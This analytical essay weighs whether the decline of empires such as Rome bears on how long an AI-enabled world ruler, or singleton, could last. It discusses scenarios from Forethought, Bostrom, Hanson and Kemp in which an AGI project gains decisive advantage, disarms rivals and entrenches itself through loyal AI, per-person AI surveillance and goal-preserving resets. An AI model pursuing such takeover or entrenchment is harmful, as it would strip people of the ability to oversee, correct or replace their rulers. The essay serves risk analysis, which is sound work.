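# Pitfalls of drawing lessons from imperial decline for forecasts of AI rule

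## What a singleton is and why empires enter the argument

People who forecast the long-run effects of artificial intelligence sometimes ask whether one AI system, or one group of people using it, could come to rule the whole world, and for how long. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so forecasters turn to the closest precedent, large empires, and most often to Rome. Some treat Rome's fall as a sign that an AI ruler would fall too. Others examine the causes of the fall and conclude that most of them would not affect an AI ruler.

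Such a ruler is usually called a singleton, a word the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

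Rome had a fair amount of control over its territory, but it never had the power to prevent all threats to its supremacy. It always had neighbours it could not subdue, Persia above all, and its generals regularly marched on its emperors. By Bostrom's definition, no empire has been a singleton, and even a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach.

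A singleton can by definition prevent every threat to its existence, but this doesn't guarantee that it will last. It could lose that power in a century or choose to step down. Bostrom writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", so his definition leaves the question open and doesn't make historical evidence unnecessary.

The idea is much broader than world government in the usual sense. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom also counts a moral code, provided that it is universally adopted and its followers can enforce it. A singleton may contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might be nearly invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and leaving everything else alone. Bostrom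 warns against assuming that it would be as rigid and inefficient as large human bureaucracies. An argument about disputed successions or unpaid armies may apply quite well to a world dictatorship run by humans but hardly at all to a self-enforcing moral code, so anyone who thinks that singletons would decline as Rome did needs to specify which kind they mean.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good or bad. A good one could end arms races and solve other problems that states cannot solve while they compete. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because people can leave a bad state and other states can overtake or invade it. Under a singleton, people would have nowhere else to go, and there would be no other state to overtake or invade it.

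### How AGI could produce a single ruler

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all tasks, including AI research, at least as well and as cheaply as a human can. A project that built AGI could therefore use it to build better AI, then use the better AI to build the next version, with progress speeding up each round. This is usually called an intelligence explosion.

*AGI and World Government* (January 2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. The note assumes that alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can get an AI system to pursue the goals they choose. Somebody must then decide whom the system obeys when its written principles are unclear, and who may rewrite those principles. The obvious choice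 for both roles is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and every later system the AGI helps build.

If an intelligence explosion follows and nobody else quickly restrains the project, its lead could grow into what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. In Forethought's examples, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. It might also hand power back, but that would be its own choice.

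Forethought presents all this as speculative, and the writer does not plan to continue this line of work. The argument depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project relies on outside suppliers. Forethought says nobody currently knows any of these. Progress might hit bottlenecks and competitors might catch up, in which case existing governments would absorb the change. A private company is the least likely candidate for world government, since its own state can monitor and seize it. Other countries could check a state-run project by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make advanced chips, until they received a copy of the system. This pressure would be weaker against a coalition that already contains the whole chip supply chain.

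So the case for a sudden singleton is conditional, and it depends mostly on the size of the lead during a short period. None of its steps relies on the history of empires. People bring up empires when they ask what would happen next, or whether the world was heading for a single ruler anyway.

### Three arguments from the history of empires

Every empire so far has fallen or shrunk away, so we should expect an AI empire to do the same. The economist Robin Hanson raises a version of this worry in *Will World Government Rot?* He notes that empires seem consistently to rise and then fall, and asks whether global governance would decay similarly.

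People on the other side accept that empires have declined but attribute this to conditions that AI could remove, such as rulers' deaths and foreign rivals. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, makes this case at length.

Other writers focus on the long growth in the size of polities (independent political units, from city-states to empires) rather than on the fall of any one empire. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, calculate that if the trend of the last 5,000 years continued, a single world state would remain by about the year 4600. Bostrom likewise extrapolates from the growth of political organisation to a singleton.

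### Formation, duration and values

These arguments concern three different questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether a singleton forms, the second is whether it lasts, and the third is whether its values last. The last two differ because a ruler can stay in place while its aims change completely.

The growth of polities is evidence about whether a world state will form, but it gives little reason to think that one would last. If a world state formed in 4600 and broke up in 4700, the long trend would look much the same. Taagepera and Nemčok stress that projections are not predictions, and that a hundred years has often thoroughly changed the number and size of states. The trend would also take another 2,500 years to reach a single state, so it has little bearing on whether one AGI project could take over within a few years, by a mechanism that no earlier conqueror had.

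The fall of empires is evidence about how long a singleton might last, but all those empires had rivals beyond their borders. A singleton, by definition, has no rivals that can threaten it, so the forecaster has to work out how many of the empires would still have fallen without rivals.

A regime and its values need not last equally long. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers the survival of values much more important than whether "some particular individual or regime persists". A dictator might rule for a thousand years but have a change of heart in the tenth year. A constitution can also outlive everyone who wrote it. Forethought gives the example of the American founders, whose liberal values have lasted about two and a half centuries in modified but recognisable form. Writers on AI use the term "lock-in" for an event after which some important feature of the long-term future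 is far less uncertain than before. That feature might be who rules or what the rulers want, and an argument that one is locked in may not show that the other is.

Separating the questions also matters for estimating probabilities. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly divides its subject into three steps. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, then dominate at least a substantial part of the world, then entrench itself indefinitely. Each step might fail even if the one before it succeeds. Using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of the whole sequence below 1%. Even if that figure is wrong, a strong argument about one step cannot establish how likely the whole sequence is.

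### The Roman dates

Historians date the Roman Empire from 27 BC, when Octavian, the winner of the Republic's last civil wars, took the name Augustus and became the first emperor. Rome already held much conquered territory by then, so the date marks a change of government more than the start of an empire in the ordinary sense. In AD 330 the emperor Constantine moved the capital east to the city he renamed Constantinople. When Theodosius I died in 395, one of his sons took the western half and the other the eastern half, and the division was permanent.

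In 410 the Visigoths, a Gothic people led by Alaric, sacked the city of Rome. No foreign enemy had taken the city for almost 800 years and the news appalled contemporaries, but the western court had already moved to Ravenna and the western empire carried on for another two generations. The conventional date for its end is 476. In that year the general Odoacer deposed a young emperor, Romulus Augustulus, and named no successor. (Even this date is a little untidy, because Julius Nepos, whom the eastern court still recognised as emperor in the West, lived until 480.)

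The eastern half of the Roman Empire survived. Modern historians call it Byzantium, but its medieval citizens called themselves *Rhomaioi*, Romans, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Byzantium (ca. 330–1453)*. In 1204 the western European armies of the Fourth Crusade captured Constantinople and set up their own state. A Byzantine government in exile at Nicaea, in western Asia Minor, won the city back in 1261 and ruled a much smaller territory. The Ottoman Turks took Constantinople for good in 1453.

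The Roman Empire, counted from 27 BC, lasted 502 years if it ended in 476 and 1,479 years if it ended in 1453. A writer can therefore make Rome look fragile or durable by choosing the end date.

The eastern empire also shows that a state and its values can survive without each other. Christianity replaced the old gods as the official religion in the late 300s, and Greek later became the official language of state and church. A subject of Augustus would have found much of medieval Constantinople foreign, though its people claimed his empire as their own. The state ended in 1453, but the Christianity that had spread from Constantinople through the Slavic lands survived.

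### Hazard rates and reference classes

Turning this history into a forecast involves two ideas from statistics, the hazard rate and memorylessness. The hazard rate is the chance that a surviving polity ends within the next short period, such as a year. Ciliberti (2025) studied 168 empires in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* and found a mean lifespan of 298 years. If the hazard rate never changed with age, that mean would imply that about 1 in 300 surviving empires ends each year. An empire would then have about a 71% chance of surviving another century, whether it was new or already 500 years old. Statisticians call lifespans with this property memoryless.

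At the same rate, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 3.5%, and the chance of lasting ten thousand is practically zero. If the rate were one in a million per year, the chance of lasting ten thousand years would rise to 99%, but the chance of lasting a million would still be only about 37%. To last as long as civilisation, a ruler would therefore need a hazard rate that keeps falling, and much of the dispute about AI is over whether anything could produce one.

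A constant risk of ending fits Ciliberti's data well. But an article on the website Resilience quotes other researchers who found that, in two databases of past states, this risk rose over the first two centuries and then stayed high.

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that group. Suppose the question is whether a new AI-backed regime would last a hundred years. With Ciliberti's empires as the reference class, the constant-rate model gives the 71% above. But none of the three twentieth-century totalitarian regimes that 80,000 Hours lists has reached a hundred years, so using them gives a base rate of zero so far. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, the Soviet regime fell in its eighth decade, and North Korea's Kim dynasty had reached 76 years and was still in power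 when the profile appeared.

The gap is partly an artefact, because the Kim dynasty has not yet had a hundred years to last and there are only three cases. The figures also measure different things. An empire's lifespan covers a whole state, which may pass through many governments, while the totalitarian figures cover single regimes. Rome had dozens of emperors and several civil wars and still counts as one empire. Before using either base rate to estimate how long an AI singleton would last, a forecaster has to decide whether it is more like a state or a single regime.

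## The case that an AI ruler would decay as empires did

People argue from the fall of empires to the fall of an AI ruler in two ways. The inductive argument is simply that every past empire fell, so an AI ruler probably would too. The mechanistic argument is that particular processes wore empires down and would wear down an AI ruler as well. Most writers mix the two, although an objection can defeat one without defeating the other.

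### Why some systems rot

Robin Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* gives a very general version of the mechanism form. It's about global governance and doesn't mention AI. Hanson includes in global governance both bodies such as the United Nations and the informal consensus among the world's elites that makes countries reluctant to differ much from each other on medicine, finance, nuclear power and much else. Scholars have already listed many costs and benefits of larger-scale governance, and he wants to add rot to the costs.

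He starts by observing that some systems improve with time while others decay. Earth's biosphere has slowly accumulated innovations and spread into new niches, but each organism in it grows for a while, then declines and dies. He suggests that most species may slowly rot too, because they adapt to fairly stable surroundings. A few species live in changing surroundings that force them to stay flexible, and these matter more than the rest in the long run.

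Software best shows how rot works. A program usually begins as a set of modules, parts that engineers can change separately. Then customers want new features, the hardware changes, and the engineers make haphazard alterations that leave one module depending on another. A change in one place then forces changes elsewhere, so every change takes more work and the engineers make fewer of them. Streamlining the whole structure, which programmers call refactoring, helps only for a time. Hanson says engineers almost always end up discarding a large system and writing a new one from scratch.

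Hanson thinks legal systems become tangled in the same way. He treats the simpler legal code ordered by Justinian, the sixth-century eastern Roman emperor, as a refactoring of Roman law. Napoleon later adapted that code and spread it across Europe, about 350 years after the last Roman state disappeared. So simplifying a legal system can apparently keep it in use much longer, even if it can't save the state that made the laws.

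The evidence on firms is less helpful to Hanson than he suggests. He cites research showing that older firms grow more slowly, and concludes that individual firms rot. But he also cites a 2015 study by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, and reports from it that the rate at which firms die does not seem to depend on their age. In statistical terms, firms' lifespans are memoryless. An old firm is more sluggish than a young one but no closer to death, so a system can get worse at what it does without its hazard rate going up. (Hanson later added a link to a 2023 study in which ancient states did become more vulnerable with age.)

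Hanson discusses empires in a single sentence. He cites *Secular Cycles* (2009) by Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov for their rise and fall, and says the pattern suggests that empires rot as well. He describes a process by which software and law rot, but for empires he offers only this pattern and doesn't try to show that growing interdependence brought any of them down.

### Losing outside competition

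Hanson worries especially about world government because it would remove competition. Industries with many diverse firms seem to keep growing and innovating, even though individual firms slow down with age. Innovation drops sharply when a handful of firms dominate, or when regulators everywhere impose the same intrusive rules. For example, he blames strong regulation for a great rise in the cost of nuclear power.

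By analogy, a world of competing states could stay healthy even as each state decayed, because less decayed states would overtake the others. A single world government would have no such rival. Hanson also repeats an older worry that governments without outside competition are freer to fight internal battles, suppress dissent, entrench themselves and engage in rent seeking (using political influence to gain wealth without producing any).

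Hanson's essay ends with questions, not a forecast. He asks whether global governance is more like an open field of competition or more like a single organism, firm or empire, which features determine whether a system renews itself or rots, and whether it would be enough to keep such systems very simple and modular. Citing him as predicting the fall of a world government, let alone of an AI, overstates his claim.

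It's also unclear whether a decayed singleton would fall. Engineers throw out old software because they can write a replacement, and customers leave a slow firm because another firm will serve them. Bostrom points out that a stagnant state today may adopt its neighbours' technologies, and that flourishing societies abroad may inspire its people to reform it or revolt. A singleton would have no neighbours to provide technology or inspiration. If Hanson is right about competition, an AI ruler might govern worse and worse and still stay in power for a very long time. His argument therefore supports a forecast of stagnation better than one of collapse.

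Hanson later proposed an account of how civilisations decay in *Civs Rot*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He divides the history of an impressive civilisation into four periods: poor, divided and stable; rich, unified and rising; rich, unified and falling; and poor, divided and stable again. Wealth and unity have not yet changed when the rise turns into a fall, so Hanson infers that something else went bad first, which he calls culture. One possible cause is drift. A large, rich civilisation may have less variety among its local cultures and less pressure weeding out the bad ones, while its customs and circumstances change faster, so harmful habits could build up. He compares this with corporate cultures, which tend to go bad even when chief executives have strong incentives to prevent it.

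Hanson starts from civilisations at their most impressive, which is a problem because anything picked at its best usually looks worse both before and after, even if success does it no harm. Hanson accepts that this selection effect explains the poor period before the rise, but denies that it affects the comparison with the decline. Yet he describes the decline as "regression to the mean". If a culture is good mostly through luck, its later decline may show only that the luck ended.

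### Inequality and extraction

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks that large societies decay because some people dominate others. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) uses the word "Goliath" instead of "civilisation", after the biblical giant whom David killed with a single stone. A Goliath is any set of hierarchies that gives some people power over others, and with it control of energy and labour. The Roman Goliath included the state and the hierarchies of master over slave, rich over poor and man over woman. Kemp's main thesis is that Goliaths "contain the seeds of their own demise".

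*Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes three conditions that Kemp says allow a Goliath to form. Rulers need resources that they can easily see, steal and store, such as grain. They need weapons that a small group can monopolise, as early rulers did with bronze. They also need what Kemp calls caged land, territory that people can't easily leave.

Once a Goliath exists, its elites compete for status and take more and more from everyone else. Kemp calls this process "diminishing returns on extraction", according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Goliath's Curse*. Too many ambitious people chase a limited number of high positions, which leads to coups and rebellions. Eventually there is a revolt or a shock such as a drought, and the elites handle it badly because they care most about keeping power.

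Wismayer retells Kemp's example of Çatalhöyük, a town that arose about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For roughly a thousand years its houses were of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then some houses became larger. Economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries. A few centuries later the town was empty. Kemp finds similar sequences in Mali, Mexico and the Mississippi valley.

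A sequence like this fits Kemp's thesis but doesn't prove it, since inequality might rise before a collapse without causing it. Very unequal societies have also survived for a long time. The Byzantine Empire, which Kemp mentions as an extreme case, lasted more than a thousand years. A process that takes anywhere from a few decades to a millennium gives a forecaster little idea of when a particular ruler will fall.

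Kemp believes the past still applies because modern society has intensified the things that collapse destroys. It uses far more energy than any ancient society, packs more people into cities and has put almost all habitable land under state control. He adds that "basic human psychology" has not changed. This is a reasonable basis for comparing ancient humans with modern ones, but a superintelligent machine might not have human psychology.

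Kemp treats AI mostly as something that strengthens the present Goliath. In *The Cost of Greatness*, Kilian (2025) quotes Kemp calling data a "crucial new lootable resource". Intelligence agencies collect it for mass surveillance, and companies collect it to train AI systems and target advertisements. The notes to El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now* quote him calling AI an accelerant of arms races, surveillance and extraction. Kemp's name for what might follow is "Silicon Goliath", which Wismayer describes as a future in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom.

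Kemp doesn't promise that the Silicon Goliath would fall as the others did. In a passage from the end of his book, which Bacchus (2026) reproduces in *thought for today a world in chains*, he gives the present global Goliath three possible paths. He thinks self-termination is the most likely. The others are "a world in chains" and a world in which people manage to control the Goliath, which he considers highly unlikely. A lasting AI tyranny would fit the world in chains quite well, so Kemp's theory of collapse allows for the outcome that people try to rule out by citing the fall of empires.

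Much of the self-termination that Kemp fears also depends on rivalry. He traces nuclear stockpiles and the race for military drones to competition between countries and companies. A singleton would have no equal to race against, which would remove one of the main dangers on his list but wouldn't protect it from a ruined climate or a new disease.

### Arguing from the record alone

The inductive form is common in popular writing about AI. *The empire always falls* (Westenberg, 2026) begins with a Roman citizen in AD 117 who would have found it hard to imagine the empire not existing. Westenberg thinks people now make the same mistake about OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Westenberg also cites the British Empire, which held about a quarter of the world's land around 1900 and lost nearly all of it within fifty years, and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, which had roughly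 half of the American smartphone market in 2007 and whose co-chief executive concluded that the iPhone couldn't work as advertised. Westenberg asks why AI companies should escape a pattern that has held for every empire and corporation.

This is persuasive as a warning that today's leading companies may not stay ahead. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will keep spreading, because smartphones did not disappear when the BlackBerry did. The BlackBerry's maker, Research In Motion, also lost to competitors, which a singleton would not have to fear. Westenberg's example of Nokia is more relevant. Its middle managers were so afraid of their bosses' reactions that they stopped passing bad news upwards. A ruler with no rivals could make terrible decisions for the same reason if it relied on subordinates who had something to hide, though this argument rests on a mechanism rather than on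 historical analogy.

Hanson makes the inductive argument with numbers in *This Too Shall Pass*, also on Overcoming Bias. He lists ten past civilisations: Rome, the Maya, the Khmer, Han China, Byzantium, Mesopotamia, the Inca, the Aztecs, Egypt and the Indus valley. He estimates that their median decline was more than 80% and that the median time from peak to trough was about two and a half centuries. The world economy, by contrast, has grown over the long run, and its worst documented setback was the Black Death of the 1300s, which killed about 16% of the world's people.

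Hanson reconciles the two trends with a simple model. Civilisations appear at random, rise and fall, and the later ones rise higher, so the world total can grow even though each civilisation declines. The largest civilisation has also held a growing share of the world economy. If today's world is a single civilisation, linked by trade, travel and talk, then nearly everything would decline with it. Hanson predicts a big fall within the next few centuries, and calculates that an 80% decline could leave about 1.6 billion people.

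For ten falls in ten cases, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance that an unbroken run will continue, gives a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, that the next case will end in a fall. But the rule assumes that the next case is the same kind of thing as the previous ten. It doesn't predict when the fall will come, so an AI ruler that fell after a million years would still fit the pattern. "Every past empire fell" is also true partly by definition, since an empire that was still standing would not be a past empire.

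Hanson answers people who say that this time is different by pointing out that each of the old civilisations also had a thousand unique features, none of which saved it. That's fair, but a new feature could save a civilisation if it removed a cause of decline. Hanson seems to recognise this, because he then argues about causes instead of just counting cases. He goes through the ten leading theories of why civilisations fell and finds that only invasion by outsiders is much less plausible today.

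Readers of Overcoming Bias pressed him on invasion. One objected that the old rises and falls depended on competition between civilisations, so we might learn little from them about a monopoly. Someone replied in the same thread that much past decline came from internal decay, and that invaders mostly finish off civilisations that are already weakened. This is probably the best defence of applying the record to a singleton. But it shows only that a singleton might weaken, because invaders still finished off the weakened civilisations and a singleton would face none.

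### What would have to be true of an AI singleton

The inductive form of the argument applies only if an AI singleton belongs in the same class as Rome and the Khmer. The mechanism form applies only if the process in question caused decline in the past and an AI singleton has whatever that process acts on.

Hanson's argument about interdependence is the easiest to apply to an AI ruler, because the ruler would itself run on software. We don't know whether it could simplify its own code and rules faster than they became tangled. Cultural drift requires a population of agents whose habits can change without correction, which could describe a society of many AI systems. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked why we should expect superintelligences to drift less than people. The reply gave no reason, but nobody has shown that they would drift as much.

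Kemp's process requires elites who compete for high positions and live off other people's work. A human dictatorship armed with AI would have such an elite at first. A single machine with one set of goals might have no elite, and it would gain little from exploiting human workers if robots did the work. Ikenberry's *Foreign Affairs* review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), lists other factors that Kemp finds in past collapses, including territorial overreach, corruption and environmental damage. A singleton that already ruled the whole Earth could overreach territorially only in space. Corruption would depend on whether its agents had interests of their own. Environmental damage could threaten any ruler that depends on the physical world.

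Bostrom answered part of this case in 2005, long before Kemp's book. He warned against assuming that a singleton would have the usual faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, lack of imagination, inefficiency, and a tendency to micromanage and to expand their own powers. Some singletons would have these faults, but others might not. He conceded that extra layers of administration would substantially burden some types, to a degree that depended on their structure and technology.

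This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an AI ruler would be a bigger version of the late Roman civil service. It shows that decay of that kind is avoidable, but it doesn't establish how likely a real singleton would be to avoid it. It also leaves part of Hanson's case unanswered. Even without ambitious officials or dull committees, software can rot because people keep adding to it and it becomes tangled.

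Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the ones that work best, and that a good singleton might keep a range of different societies inside its borders. Either would bring back some of the competition that Hanson thinks keeps a system from decaying. But competition removes decayed states and firms by replacing them, and a singleton must prevent any internal threat to its supremacy, so it could never let one of those variants or societies grow strong enough to replace it.

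## The case that an AI ruler could last where empires did not

Individual empires fell, but over thousands of years people have also organised themselves into larger and larger units. Bostrom uses this longer history to argue that a singleton will probably form. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international bodies. He thinks that extrapolating the trend points to a singleton, and considers it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. (Taagepera and Nemčok's projection of a world state around 4600 is a measured version of the same idea.)

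Besides pointing to the trend, Bostrom expects better surveillance, lie detection, communications and AI to make a singleton easier to form, though widespread cryptography could make a centralised one harder. Disasters might also speed up its formation, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war.

A trend is weak evidence unless there is some reason for it to continue. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) collects several possible reasons from theories of international relations. After 1945 some realists, who think states mainly seek security, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world of separate states too dangerous to last. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Alexander Wendt expects a world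 state within about 200 years, because people want others to recognise them as equals and only a world state could guarantee this. Liberal theorists expect trade and shared institutions to bind countries together until war is practically impossible. World trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

The realist John Mearsheimer thinks that oceans prevent any state from projecting enough military power to dominate the globe, and that states will not peacefully submit to institutions that serve other states. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, long-range drones, nuclear-powered fleets and cyber weapons have made oceans less of a barrier. They leave his point about institutions to his liberal critics.

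Even if Mearsheimer is wrong, these theories give some reason to expect a more orderly world but much less reason to expect a singleton, because most of them describe arrangements without a single ruler. Daniel Deudney wants several separate authorities to share control of nuclear weapons so that no single centre can take over. A worldwide version of the European Union might prevent wars without having any agency that could defeat every threat to its supremacy.

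### What *AGI and Lock-in* claims

Bostrom's trend doesn't show how a ruler would stay in power. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, tries to explain this in detail. It concludes that, with AGI, people could feasibly build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The institution would first need the backing of most of the world's strongest economies and armies, along with the means to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues conclude only that this is feasible, and they accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goals they could never change.

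They name four things that have made governments unstable in the past: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology that favours new values, and internal rebellion. They say the list is not exhaustive and use it only to argue that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will be impossible. A process missing from the list, such as the tangling of rules that Hanson describes, might still bring down a ruler who had dealt with all four.

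### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Foreigners can also destabilise a state without invading it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously "richer and happier". Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

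A world government would have no foreign countries to threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues add that such a government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so we can learn little from the fact that none has existed yet. But this step of the argument doesn't depend on AI. The ruler is safe from foreign rivals because the argument assumes that it has already conquered or absorbed them.

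Holden Karnofsky considers rivalry the hardest source of change to remove. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he imagines governments of digital people, meaning minds like ours that run on computers, and points out that they could still attack each other. Rivalry might end if the first country to develop advanced AI quickly gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space turned out to be easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill makes a similar argument about defence, but admits that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a way past them. Karnofsky is far from confident in his reasoning and calls this one of the less developed parts of his work.

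Finnveden and colleagues accept that an alien civilisation might still be stronger than Earth's ruler, but they expect no contact for billions of years.

### Ageing and succession

Authoritarian rulers die, and their successors may want different things. In democracies, new generations of voters gradually replace old ones. According to Caplan, succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

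Caplan and Sandberg are measuring different things, so both could be right. Caplan looks at changes of ideology in two regimes, while Sandberg estimates how long individual dictators hold office. The average dictator probably loses power to rivals or crowds well before old age, so a cure for ageing would not help him much. Stalin and Mao had mostly overcome their rivals and stayed in power until they died, and their successors then changed course. Death seems to matter most to rulers who have already dealt with the other threats. Sandberg's figure is therefore a good reason to expect little from removing ageing alone, but it doesn't show that removing all four causes together would achieve as little.

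An AGI would not age, and copies of it in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody interfered from outside.

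A government made up of copies of Stalin might not last, because Stalin wanted power for himself. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human brain could come into conflict, since each copy might pursue its own happiness. This is one reason they prefer newly designed AI systems to copies of people.

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, makes the more general objection that living forever produces neither stable values nor world domination. Cities, firms and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die of old age either, but people keep changing it and it degrades. Biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. So a long-lived ruler needs some other way to keep its goals, which Finnveden and colleagues try to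 provide.

### New technology and new values

Agriculture brought large groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, which probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect technology to stop causing such changes at technological maturity, when civilisation has invented all major technologies.

Nobody knows whether new ideas will ever run out. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib discuss the possibility that they never will, citing Michael Nielsen's argument that finding the basic laws of a field may start an explosion of innovation. Computer science, for example, kept producing inventions long after mathematicians had worked out what it means to compute something.

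Finnveden and colleagues' second answer doesn't depend on maturity. They argue that if one coalition already dominates the world and controls as many loyal AI systems as it wants, a new invention is very unlikely to let a powerless group overtake it. This seems right about threats from powerless groups. But Protestantism also won over princes who already had armies, and a new idea could change a dominant ruler in the same way. For an AI ruler, that danger depends on how firmly the AI holds its goals.

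### Internal rebellion

Coups and revolutions have ended many states. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of successful rebellion. In one, soldiers or police join the rebels or stand aside. In the other, the rebels win even though the regime's supporters keep fighting. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, no human soldier would be in a position to switch sides. And if those systems were numerous and powerful enough, an uprising by everyone else would fail.

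In the extreme case, the ruler could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight graphics processors, which together could probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain. Watching one person around the clock would then cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average income, so the plan depends on computing becoming cheaper. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the cost under $900 per person a year.

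Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a ruler would need so much surveillance. It would have to stop people from building weapons that could challenge it and from escaping into space to found a rival. It might also have to suppress any ideas that could corrupt its AI systems. Their main worry is hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

Goldstein and Salib object that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into the same conflicts with rulers that human subjects have. AI agents with little wealth, for example, might want the ruler to tax and redistribute it. Cheap new weapons could also make ordinary citizens more dangerous to governments. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that they assume loyal AI and enough surveillance to stop people from building such weapons. This is a fair answer, but it means that replacing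 human soldiers with machines solves the ruler's loyalty problem only if someone has found a way to make AI loyal.

### How digital copies avoid errors

Manuscripts pick up mistakes as people copy them, and old officials cannot pass on everything they know. Computers can do much better by storing the same information several times. Suppose each copy of a bit, a single 0 or 1, has a 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check. With three copies, a computer can take the value that at least two of them share. If the errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100,000. The computer then repairs the bad copies so that errors don't build up.

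The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of copies. For long enough messages, more efficient codes can make it as small as an engineer wants while increasing storage by only a modest constant factor.

Calculations need protection too, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. A simple method is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues explain that with this method, the total number of operations needed for a calculation of *w* steps is proportional to *w* log *w*. The logarithm grows so slowly that this is practical even for enormous calculations. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the number of operations needed per step.

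These methods assume that errors are mostly independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every copy stored on it, so an institution would also have to keep copies in distant places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. AI systems would be safer than humans, since stored energy or nuclear power could keep them running if dust blocked out the sun for years.

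With error correction, a record of an institution's goals could quite plausibly survive for millions of years. But error correction only protects against accidental data corruption. An AI that governs a changing world has to learn, and learning changes the AI even when every computer works perfectly. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, new experiences could alter them. Error correction would then preserve the altered goals as accurately as it would have preserved the originals. Similarly, in Hanson's example, software can rot without any copying errors.

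### Resetting a ruler to an earlier version

Finnveden and colleagues propose to deal with drift by going back to earlier versions of the AI. An institution could store an AI that understood the institution's original goals and start a fresh copy whenever it faced an important decision. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. The institution could also reset its ordinary AI workers often. Less experienced copies would supervise the workers that needed long experience, because the supervisors would have had less opportunity to drift.

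This would be a powerful tool, and no Roman emperor had anything like it. But a copy from a thousand years ago would have to learn about the modern world before it could judge a modern dispute, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies the same facts in different orders and comparing their conclusions. If the copies permanently disagreed, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject in future.

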